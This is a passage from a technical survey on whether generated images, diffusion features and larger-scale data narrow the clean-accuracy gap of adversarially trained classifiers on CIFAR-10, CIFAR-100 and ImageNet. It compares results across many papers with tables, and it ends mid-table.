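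*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) objects that methods with generated data use the same photographs as standard adversarial training but far more computation, along with an extra model for the pseudo-labels. Sehwag and colleagues needed 23.8 hours on a cluster of four graphics processors to sample a million DDPM images. Training the classifier for longer on the original photographs is no substitute, since doubling the training time lowered clean accuracy in the 2020 experiments by Gowal's team. If the benefit comes from computation, it must come mostly from training and sampling the generator.

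### Choosing which images to use

Some generated images are ambiguous or wrongly labeled, so researchers have tried to select the best ones. For BigGAN and VDVAE, Gowal and colleagues sampled five million images and kept the 100,000 in each class that the ordinary classifier scored highest. Sehwag and colleagues discarded an image if two classifiers labeled it differently and both were less than 90% confident. This filter raised robust accuracy by only 0.1 points.

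They also scored DDPM images with the network that tells generated images from real ones under attack. When they divided six million images into ten groups by score, the most realistic-looking group gave up to 4 points more robust accuracy than the least realistic-looking one. In practice, selecting the best 10 million of 15 million images helped much less, raising the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10 from 60.3% to 60.6% and its clean accuracy from 86.7% to 87.0%.

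However, realism may not be the right goal. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023) studied two Gaussian classes with centers μ and −μ. Generated classes with centers farther apart, at cμ and −cμ with c above 1, reduced the number of samples needed for robustness, and in simulations they could work better than samples from the real distribution. The best direction for the generated centers is μ for clean accuracy, but μ with ε subtracted from every coordinate for robust accuracy. Unless these directions coincide, no single set of generated data is ideal for both.

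They therefore changed how a diffusion model generates images. At each denoising step, their method adds the gradient of a contrastive loss, which pushes an image away from others in the same batch, especially those likely to belong to other classes. On CIFAR-10, they compared guided and unguided images for two sampling methods and three dataset sizes. Guidance raised robust accuracy in five of the six comparisons, but by at most 0.71 points. Clean accuracy rose in three and fell in three, so guidance hasn't clearly narrowed the clean-accuracy gap.

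Extra images can be given less weight instead of being discarded. Xing and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the weight early in training, using the difference in adversarial loss between the original and extra data. They tested it on airplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, with 1,000 labeled photographs and 18,000 extra ones, half of them from irrelevant classes. The algorithm raised robust accuracy from 86.2% with equal weights to 87.7%, about the same as with the best fixed weight.

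### What a generator can contribute without its images

Huang and colleagues asked whether a diffusion model could help a classifier without generating images. To remove noise from a picture, the model has to compute internal features that describe what the picture contains. They added a term to the training loss that pushes the classifier's features for an attacked image toward the diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy version of the same image. The diffusion model stays fixed, and the final classifier runs without it.

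Adversarially training a WRN-34-10 with features from a diffusion model, using only the original CIFAR-10 photographs, raised its clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and its robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. The gain in clean accuracy is about as large as Raghunathan and colleagues got from half a million web photographs, although their network and baseline were different. Since the diffusion model had trained on the same photographs, standard adversarial training must not have used all the useful information in them. Measuring the effect on the accuracy gap would also require training an ordinary classifier with the same features.

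Learning to generate images seems to contribute to the benefit, beyond any assumptions built into the diffusion model's architecture. Huang and colleagues trained the same encoder to classify noisy images instead of removing the noise, then used its features in the same way. With a million generated images, robust accuracy was 62.62% with the classifier's features, compared with 64.09% with the diffusion features and 63.35% with neither.

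Diffusion features and generated images also affect a classifier differently. Huang and colleagues counted how many principal components of its internal features a classifier needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. A classifier trained with standard adversarial training needed 14. Adding generated images reduced the number to 11, while adding diffusion features instead raised it to 42. They suggest the number may fall because generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and they doubt that image quality is the main reason such images help.

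## How much clean accuracy generated images recover

The first models adversarially trained on images from a diffusion model gained much more robust accuracy than clean accuracy. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a million DDPM images. They compared this with using half a million web photographs from Tiny Images, and with CutMix, which replaces part of a training image with a patch from another.

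| Added to the training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.32% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | 86.22% | 57.50% |
| 1 million DDPM images | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| 1 million DDPM images and CutMix | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| 500,000 web photographs | 89.42% | 63.05% |

The DDPM images produced about three quarters of the robustness gain that web photographs gave, but only a third of the gain in clean accuracy. CutMix, which needs no new images, raised clean accuracy slightly more than a million generated images did.

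Gowal and colleagues increased the number of DDPM images to 100 million and trained for 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images each. A WRN-28-10 reached 87.50% clean and 63.38% robust accuracy, and a WRN-70-16 reached 88.74% and 66.10%. Both clean accuracies were less than two points higher than with a million images.

On CIFAR-100, a million DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 from 30.03% to 33.49%, while clean accuracy fell from 60.86% to 60.46%. Wrong pseudo-labels may explain the drop, since an ordinary WRN-28-10 classifies only about 80% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly. Experiments with web photographs had already suggested that poor pseudo-labels limit clean accuracy more than robust accuracy.

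### A better generator, with training length held fixed

Two years later, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far generated images are from real ones, and lower is better. EDM's CIFAR-10 images have an FID of about 1.8, compared with 3.3 for DDPM's. EDM can also generate images of a requested class, so each image comes with a label.

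To measure the effect of quantity, Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of EDM images. Each epoch contained 50,000 images, usually 15,000 originals and 35,000 generated ones, so a larger set of generated images did not lengthen training. The clean figures are each network's highest clean accuracy on the test set during training. The last column gives the epoch with the best robust accuracy on a validation set.

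| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% | 91 |
| 50,000 | 86.15% | 55.71% | 171 |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% | 274 |
| 200,000 | 89.71% | 59.91% | 365 |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% | 395 |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% | 394 |
| 5 million | 91.15% | 64.05% | 395 |
| 10 million | 91.25% | 64.19% | 396 |
| 20 million | 91.17% | 64.27% | 399 |
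| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% | 395 |

Adding a million generated images raised clean accuracy by 6.6 points and robust accuracy by 9.0, with the same network and the same amount of training. Without generated images, the network began to overfit after about 90 epochs, so the remaining 300 were useless or harmful. With them, the best epoch came at the end of training, so part of the gain came from making those later epochs useful.

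Clean accuracy hardly changed beyond a million images. The differences are no larger than the 0.15-point variation Wang and colleagues found when they repeated one setting five times. They attribute the plateau to the limited capacity of the WRN-28-10, which has 36 million weights.

The experiment can't establish this, because 400 epochs of training use at most about 16 million generated images, so many of the images in the 20 and 50 million sets were never used. Image selection also differed between the sets. For the million-image set, Wang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the 20% that an ordinary classifier scored highest, but they used the larger sets unfiltered.

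Longer training is a better test of how much clean accuracy generated images can recover. With 20 million images and a larger batch size, clean accuracy rose from 91.27% after 400 epochs to 92.08% after 800 and 92.43% after 1,200. Doubling the length to 2,400 epochs raised it only to 92.58%, while robust accuracy rose from 66.31% to 67.31%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered clean accuracy from 84.41% to 83.60%, even at the best checkpoint.

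If capacity were the main limit on clean accuracy, a larger network should gain more from extra images and training. Going from a million images to 50 million, with several times as many epochs and a larger batch, improved the two networks as follows:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Gain (points) | Robust accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 91.12% to 92.27% | 1.15 | 63.35% to 67.17% | 3.82 |
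| WRN-70-16 | 91.98% to 93.25% | 1.27 | 65.54% to 70.69% | 5.15 |

The larger network, which has seven times as many weights as the smaller one, gained noticeably more in robust accuracy but almost the same amount in clean accuracy. Capacity therefore explains the plateau in robust accuracy better than the plateau in clean accuracy.

Wang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model, a WRN-70-16, reaches 93.25% clean accuracy, 8.7 points more than the WRN-28-10 trained without generated images. The first million generated images account for 6.6 of those points. The other 2.1 came from a larger network, longer training and more images combined. Longer training helped only because the generated images prevented overfitting.

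### Image quality, labels and training settings

Rebuffi's team reached 85.97% clean accuracy with a million DDPM images, while Wang's team reached 91.12% with a million EDM images after training for half as long. Better images explain only part of this difference. Wang's team also tried several other ways of generating a million images, including an older diffusion model that, like DDPM, produces unlabeled images.

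| Source of the million images | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, original sampler | 10.06 | 86.97% | 60.53% |
| Older model, improved sampler | 2.98 | 88.09% | 61.46% |
| EDM, no requested class, 20 steps | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |
| EDM, requested class, 5 steps | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| EDM, requested class, 10 steps | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| EDM, requested class, 20 steps | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |

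The older model with the improved sampler has nearly the same FID as DDPM, but clean accuracy was 2.1 points higher than in Rebuffi's experiment, probably because of the training settings. Switching to EDM without specifying classes added another 1.7 points, and specifying them added 1.4 more. This breakdown is approximate because the generators differ in more than FID.

The benefit of requesting a class goes beyond image quality. EDM images generated with a requested class gave 1.2 points more clean accuracy than those generated without one, despite a worse FID (2.48 against 1.96). An ordinary classifier with 96.15% accuracy labeled the images generated without a requested class, so wrong labels are again a plausible cause of the difference.

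FID is also a poor guide to clean accuracy across different generators. EDM's images after five sampling steps were far from realistic, with an FID of 35.54. Yet training on them gave higher clean accuracy than training on the older model's images, which had an FID of 2.98, though robust accuracy was 3.7 points lower. The robust accuracy reported for the five-step images may be wrong, because it is slightly higher than the accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is normally the easier test.

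Among the training settings, the TRADES weight β had the largest effect on clean accuracy. With a million EDM images, Wang and colleagues measured:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.46% | 62.32% |
| 3 | 91.83% | 63.03% |
| 5 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 8 | 90.25% | 63.19% |

Lowering β from 8 to 5 raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points without lowering robust accuracy. Lowering it further to 2 raised clean accuracy by another 1.3 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.0 point. The β = 2 network matches the clean accuracy of the best WRN-28-10, which Wang and colleagues trained on 20 million images for 2,400 epochs, but its robust accuracy is five points lower.

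Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident, added 0.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.5 of robust accuracy. The effect of batch size is less certain. In one comparison with five million images, raising it from 128 to 2,048 increased clean accuracy from 91.12% to 91.98%. But that comparison's result for a batch size of 512 is 0.7 points higher than the one in the table of image quantities, although the settings were supposedly the same. With 20 million images and 400 epochs, a batch size of 2,048 gave only 0.1 points more clean accuracy than 512.

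Rebuffi's team gained 1.4 points of clean accuracy by adding CutMix to DDPM images, but adding it to EDM images left clean accuracy unchanged and lowered robust accuracy by half a point. Four other augmentation methods changed clean accuracy by at most 0.13 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benefit of such methods depends on how researchers implement them.

With the same network, batch size and number of epochs, a million EDM images gave 91.43% clean accuracy, two points more than Rebuffi's half a million web photographs. But differences in other training settings may account for about two points, so the comparison doesn't show whether EDM images are better than real ones.

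### CIFAR-100, SVHN and TinyImageNet

The improvement on CIFAR-100 was even larger. The table gives clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second, all with a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and network | No generated images | 1 million DDPM | 1 million EDM | 50 million EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.86% / 30.03% | 60.46% / 33.49% | 70.21% / 38.69% | 75.22% / 42.67% |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 92.87% / 56.83% | 94.15% / 60.90% | 95.19% / 61.85% | 95.56% / 64.01% |

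A million EDM images raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by more than nine points, whereas DDPM images had slightly lowered it. EDM had a lower FID (2.09 compared with 5.58), and its images came with labels. The final clean accuracy of 75.22% is six points above the best result from the 2020 experiments with web photographs, though the network trained on a hundred times as many images.

Results on TinyImageNet suggest that this won't hold for every dataset. Wang and colleagues first trained EDM only on TinyImageNet's own 100,000 images. A million images from that generator raised clean accuracy from 51.56% to 53.62% and robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. Using an EDM trained on all of ImageNet gave 65.19% clean and 31.30% robust accuracy, so most of that gain depended on photographs outside the TinyImageNet training set. A shortage of photographs per class can't be the whole reason the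 first generator helped so little, because CIFAR-100 also has only 500 per class.

### Higher accuracy from the same images

Wu, Song and colleagues raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 95.76% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, using the same 50 million images as Wang's team. They replaced the wide residual network with a vision transformer (ViT), which splits an image into small patches and learns how they relate to one another. ViT-L/2 is a larger version of ViT-B/2.

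| Model | β | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, from Wang and colleagues | 5 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 5 | 2,000 | 93.39% | 70.98% |
| ViT-B/2 | 3 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 3 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 3 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

At the same β, the switch to a transformer added only 0.14 points of clean accuracy. A lower β and longer training added about one point each, and the larger transformer added 0.4. None of the 2.5-point improvement came from new data. Wu and colleagues also trained the smaller transformer with β = 2 and got 95.21% clean and 71.22% robust accuracy. The earlier setting, β = 5, had given 1.8 points less clean accuracy and no more robust accuracy.

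Wu and colleagues also varied the share of original photographs in the training data. After 1,000 epochs on generated images alone, a ViT-B/2 had 94.41% clean accuracy, compared with 94.40% when a tenth of the images were originals, so the classifier hardly needed the photographs that the generator had already learned from. Training only on the originals gave 77.16%, partly because the model overfit and they used its final checkpoint.

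The diffusion features that Huang and colleagues used without generated images also help when training includes generated images. They raised the clean accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained on 20 million images from 92.44% to 93.17% and its robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%. For a ViT-B/2 trained on 50 million, clean accuracy rose from 94.35% to 95.13% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. On CIFAR-100, the features raised the clean accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained with a million images from 68.34% to 69.85%.

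The features improve clean accuracy less as the number of generated images grows. They added 4.6 points with no generated images, on a slightly different network, 1.2 points with a million and 0.7 with 20 million. Some decline is natural because fewer errors remain, but the share of errors that the features removed also fell, from 30% to 14% and then 10%. Huang and colleagues call the features and the images complementary, but these figures suggest that they also overlap.

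### Trading clean accuracy for robustness

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by robust accuracy, so its top models may not have the smallest clean-accuracy gap. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry was a WRN-94-16 trained with 300 million generated images, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The larger transformer from Wu and colleagues is more accurate on both measures but was not on the list. The WRN-70-16 from Wang and colleagues ranked first on the CIFAR-100 list.

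Some methods still trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy, even with generated images. Huang and colleagues compare their method with IKL, a modified version of the TRADES penalty. Without generated images, IKL raised both clean and robust accuracy. With 20 million generated images, it raised robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.75% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.44% to 92.16%.

Other leaderboard entries instead have higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy. The WRN-28-10 from *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) has 93.69% clean accuracy, 1.3 points higher than the best WRN-28-10 from Wang's team, but its robust accuracy is 3.4 points lower. Two entries that combine a robust WRN-70-16 with a ResNet-152 reach about 95.2% clean accuracy, with robust accuracy of 69.71% and 68.06%.

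Diffusion models have also strengthened certified defenses, which prove that no attack within the budget can change a prediction. Wang and colleagues mention this as a separate use of generative models, alongside cleaning up an attacked image before classification. According to Huang and colleagues, certified models often need more computation to run or withstand actual attacks less well than adversarially trained models, especially those trained on generated images.

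### The gap that remains

Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary WRN-28-10 networks on the original photographs to score or label generated images. These networks reached 96.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80.47% on CIFAR-100. The table compares them with the team's best adversarially trained WRN-28-10.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary | Adversarial, no generated images | Adversarial, generated images | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
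|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 96.15% | 84.55% | 92.44% | 11.6 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 96.15% | 88.60% | 95.16% | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 80.47% | 60.38% | 72.58% | 20.1 | 7.9 |

Generated images and the longer training they allow closed about two thirds of the ℓ∞ gap on CIFAR-10 and about 60% on CIFAR-100. Adding diffusion features reduced the CIFAR-10 gap to 3.0 points. The ℓ2 result without generated images comes from Rebuffi et al., and the CIFAR-100 result without them comes from a slightly deeper network, a WRN-34-10.

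The size of the gap depends heavily on which ordinary model is used for comparison. RobustBench's top robust model is 1.1 points behind the ordinary WRN-28-10 listed there, which has 94.78% clean accuracy, but 2.5 points behind the 96.15% network. The robust model is also much larger than either ordinary network.

On CIFAR-100, the larger transformer from Wu and colleagues had 82.45% clean accuracy, two points above the ordinary WRN-28-10. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, it reached 97.00%, compared with 96.15% for the ordinary WRN-28-10. But Wu and colleagues report no ordinary transformer trained on the same images, so adversarial training may still lower the transformer's clean accuracy.

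Wang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of an ordinary network trained on the generated images either. The CIFAR-10 gap would stay at 3.7 points if those images didn't help ordinary training, but it would be 4.9 points if they raised ordinary accuracy by 1.2 points, as half a million web photographs did for Raghunathan and colleagues.

The closest to a matched comparison uses DDPM images and a small network. Sehwag and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 on RobustBench, which used ten million generated images, has 84.59% clean accuracy, while their ordinarily trained ResNet-18 has 94.8%. This gap of about ten points is much wider than the gap for EDM images and a WRN-28-10, but nobody in these studies trained models both ways on EDM images.

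## Does the gap keep shrinking as data grows?

With a fixed network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy almost stops rising after the first million generated images. Either more data can no longer help much, or it helps only with a better network and better images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) varied the amount of data, the network and the image quality, and fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model improves as its size and training data grow.

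### Varying the network, the data and the image quality

Bartoldson's team trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights. The training images came from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 35.54 (clearly unrealistic) to 1.65 (slightly better than the EDM images in earlier work). They generated 100 million unique images with four of the settings and 30 million with the other three.

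Each run used between 5 million and 100 million images, nearly all of them only once. The results therefore reflect the value of new images rather than of longer training on old ones. The whole study took more than 230 training runs.

The main formula predicts the loss L from the number of weights N, the number of training images D and the images' FID, written F. With the fitted values filled in, it is

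$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

- **Network size.** The N term shrinks slowly as the network grows. Halving it takes a network about 18 times as large.
- **Amount of data.** Halving the D term takes about 20 times as many images. The term is smaller for poor images, so adding more of them removes less of the loss.
- **Floor.** The last term contains neither N nor D, so only better images can lower it.

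The formula also predicted the loss well for two generator settings the team had left out of the fit, but it fit poorly when they included the worst images.

L is the TRADES loss on test images with β = 5, so it could fall because predictions improve on clean images or because they become more stable under attack. The team converted L into robust accuracy with a linear fit to its own models, but that fit can't show whether the clean-accuracy gap closes.

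### A ceiling near 90% robust accuracy

The formula shows how much of the remaining loss more data could remove. The table lists the formula's results for the team's best model, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million weights trained on 500 million samples, and then the results when limits are removed one at a time.

| Case | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16, 500 million images, FID 1.65 | 0.70 | 74% |
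| Same network, unlimited images of the same quality | 0.62 | 79% |
| Unlimited network size, unlimited images of the same quality | 0.56 | 84% |
| Unlimited network size, unlimited perfect images | 0.48 | 90% |

Unlimited data alone would add five or six points of robust accuracy. Most of the predicted loss cannot be removed with images of this quality.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. 25,000 high-end graphics processors would need about 3,000 years to do that many. The estimate is around 700 million times the WRN-94-16's total, which was about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations by their compute formula.

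The predicted accuracy ceiling depends on the formula. The team's simplest scaling law predicts loss from computation alone and has no floor. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the main formula's floor of 0.56 for those images. Another formula, which accounts for overfitting to poor images, has a floor of 0.52 with perfect images, or about 87% robust accuracy. The conversion from loss to accuracy is also an extrapolation, since none of the team's models got far above 74%.

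### What seven times the computation bought

The WRN-94-16 led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026. Its 500 million training samples came from 300 million unique generated images, with one original photograph mixed in for every seven generated ones. The previous record holder, a WRN-70-16, used 50 million EDM images.

| Network | Weights | Relative computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
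|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, previous record | 267 million | 1 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 1 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 7 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Using six times as many unique images and about seven times the computation raised clean accuracy by 0.43 points and robust accuracy by 3.02 points. In relative terms, clean error fell by 6% and robust error by 10%.

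The scaling laws suggested that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson's team therefore kept computation fixed and trained the WRN-82-8, a network less than a third as large, on more than three times as many samples. Robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points, but clean accuracy fell slightly.

If every sevenfold increase in computation added 0.43 points, closing the remaining 2.5-point gap to the ordinary WRN-28-10 would take about 70,000 times as much computation. Two models are far too few to establish a trend, but the estimate gives a rough sense of how slowly the gap closes this way. The larger vision transformer gained much more from changes to the model and the training settings, with only 50 million unique images.

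Another run in the scaling study used 300 million generated images and no photographs. It still reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% robust accuracy, both higher than the previous record.

### Attacked images that no longer match their labels

A floor on the loss could mean that the formula is wrong, or that nobody could classify some attacked images correctly. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that the WRN-94-16 got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people classified the attacked versions, marked their confidence as low or high, and then classified the unaltered versions. The language model GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

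The people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 correctly classified 44%. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had added features of another class. The other invalid images had become too unclear to recognize.

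Assuming people would classify the remaining 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Excluding the invalid images raises human accuracy to 96.46% and the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The 90.46% figure is very close to the ceiling from the main scaling law, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this match as support for both estimates. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because their other formula with a floor puts the ceiling at about 87%.

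The study is also small. All three raters belonged to the research team, and they misread more than one in ten of the images even without an attack. The network misclassified about 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack (its clean error is 6.32%), so some of them were probably just hard. But the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might make more images invalid.

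Other work suggests that such images exist. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, in which attacked images fooled people more easily if the attack had targeted a robust network. Invalid images may therefore become more common as networks improve. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) questions the assumption that changes within 8/255 never alter the class people see.

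The argument that unlimited data would close the clean-accuracy gap assumes that perturbations preserve the correct label. If the count of 727 is about right, this assumption fails for roughly 7% of CIFAR-10 test images at the usual budget. The most accurate classifier and the most robust one could then differ even with unlimited data.

However, the study doesn't show that invalid images lower clean accuracy. Suppose an attack makes a horse look like a dog, and the network learns to call the result a horse. This lowers clean accuracy only if the network then mistakes some real dogs for horses. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker attack used in training can produce invalid images, and they show one that people could take for either a horse or a dog. During training, it would still carry the label "horse", which amounts to a labeling error. Adding photographs would not reduce the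 share of these errors, because the attack can create new ones from every new photograph. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from training as well as from tests.

### ImageNet with a billion photographs

CIFAR-10 experiments must use generated images because suitable photographs are scarce, but for ImageNet, researchers can add photographs from the web. The standard version, ImageNet-1K, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and the usual perturbation budget is 4/255.

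Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, introduced AdvXL, a method that cuts the computation of adversarial training enough to run it on more than a billion photographs. Most of the training uses shrunken images and attacks of one or two steps, and a short final stage uses larger images and three-step attacks. Web photographs come with captions instead of class labels, so a fixed text model turns each caption into a list of numbers, and the network learns to match the attacked photograph to those numbers.

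The table shows vision transformers of two sizes, with ViT-H/14 the larger. Robust accuracy is under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Network | Largest photograph collection | Samples seen in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K, 1.28 million | 0.29 billion | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 0.29 billion | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 0.83 billion | 77.2% | 58.3% |
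| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M, 400 million | 2.6 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K, 1.28 million | 0.29 billion | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 0.83 billion | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 5.2 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of new photographs, because they use the same amount of training. Ten times as many photographs added 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 1.4 points of robust accuracy. Longer training on the larger collection added another 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 2.2 of robust accuracy. Longer training on ImageNet-1K alone had given diminishing gains, so the larger collection also made the extra training worthwhile.

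In the AdvXL experiments, the clean accuracy of ViT-H/14 rose by 6.8 points and its robust accuracy by 13.3 from the smallest collection to the largest. Accuracy showed no sign of leveling off, unlike in the CIFAR-10 experiments with generated images. A likely reason is that a billion new photographs contain far more new information than samples from a generator trained on 50,000.

The best AdvXL model, a ViT-g/14 with about a billion weights, has 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best earlier model, a Swin-L trained on ImageNet-1K, had 78.9% and 59.6%. The smaller ViT-H/14 also reached 83.9% clean accuracy after an extra training stage with larger images, so the larger network improved only robustness.

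The gains also depend on the architecture. ConvNeXT, a convolutional network, had slightly higher clean accuracy than a transformer (73.9% against 73.0%) when both were small and trained on ImageNet-1K. With larger versions of both models and LAION-400M data, the transformer had higher clean accuracy (80.5% against 77.9%).

AdvXL's shortcuts also reduce clean accuracy somewhat. For a small transformer, using full-size images throughout would have raised clean accuracy from 73.0% to 75.5% and robust accuracy from 52.5% to 54.5%. A one-step attack in the final stage gave 75.0% clean accuracy but only 50.6% robust accuracy.

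### How far behind ordinary models

Wang, Li and colleagues trained no ordinary models on the same photographs, so their results show rising clean accuracy but not a narrowing gap.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, give a better idea of how much accuracy adversarial training loses. They worked with CLIP models, which learn to match photographs with captions and can then classify a photograph by choosing the class name that fits it best. They trained their own model, ΔCLIP, adversarially on DataComp-1B from the start and compared it with FARE, which takes OpenAI's finished CLIP model and briefly trains it against attacks on ImageNet photographs.

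Besides ImageNet, the table includes ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. L/14 and H/14 are model sizes, and H/14 is larger.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-A, clean | ObjectNet, clean | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, L/14 | 75.5% | 70.8% | 68.9% | not given |
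| FARE, L/14, trained at 2/255 | 74.5% | 40.6% | 53.4% | 17.4% |
| FARE, L/14, trained at 4/255 | 70.8% | 23.7% | 43.9% | 35.4% |
| ΔCLIP, H/14 | 74.8% | 46.1% | 63.3% | 60.0% |

The OpenAI and FARE models are the same size and started from the same weights, so the comparison is fairly clean. With a budget of 4/255, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points on ImageNet, but by 25 points on ObjectNet and 47 on ImageNet-A. The loss on other photographs can therefore be much larger than the gap on ImageNet. FARE's extra training was short and used only ImageNet photographs, and Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that short training on a small dataset causes overfitting.

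ΔCLIP lost much less on the other two test sets, which suggests that adversarial training on varied photographs preserves more clean accuracy. But it is larger than the other models and trained on different photographs. It reportedly loses little or no clean performance, which is true when it is compared with some smaller ordinary models. CLIPA-v2, an ordinary H/14 model trained on DataComp-1B in 2023, is a closer match. It reached 81.1% on ImageNet, 6.3 points more than ΔCLIP. The two models also differ in their captions and training losses, so not all of that difference comes from adversarial training.

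*VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust and ordinary models more broadly. When averaged by publication year, the clean accuracy of robust models peaked at 93.16% on CIFAR-10 and 77.35% on ImageNet. The best ordinary models reached 99.37% and 91.0%. The gap has narrowed over time, but in the most recent year covered it was still more than 6 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 13 on ImageNet.

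These figures compare an average robust model with the best ordinary one, which exaggerates the accuracy gap. The top ordinary models also trained on enormous outside datasets. AdvXL's best model is 7.1 points below the same 91.0%.

A better design would hold clean accuracy nearly fixed and measure what it takes to make a model robust. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) does this for text classifiers of several sizes. It measures the computation adversarial training needs to bring an attack's success rate down to 10% while keeping clean accuracy within two points of its starting value. On film reviews, larger models had an advantage by this measure. Text attacks replace words or symbols rather than changing pixel values slightly, so the result may not apply to photographs.

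### Generated images and diffusion features on ImageNet

Training on generated images can also produce very robust ImageNet models. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, half a percentage point more than AdvXL's best model. They note that earlier attempts to use generated images on ImageNet had brought only limited improvements.

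They found that the loss swung up and down during training and that these swings led to overfitting under attack. They reached 71.54% robust accuracy after developing ways to reduce the problem. Although generated images had mostly relieved overfitting on CIFAR-10, adding more images does not guarantee stable training on a larger dataset. The robust accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the clean-accuracy gap narrowed.

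Huang and colleagues report both accuracies for their 2026 ImageNet experiments, which tested generated images and diffusion features separately and together. They started from DINOv3 models, which had learned from a large collection of unlabeled photographs, and trained them adversarially on ImageNet, with or without 4 million generated images.

| Added to adversarial training | ConvNeXt-B, clean | ConvNeXt-B, robust | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, robust |
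|---|---|---|---|---|
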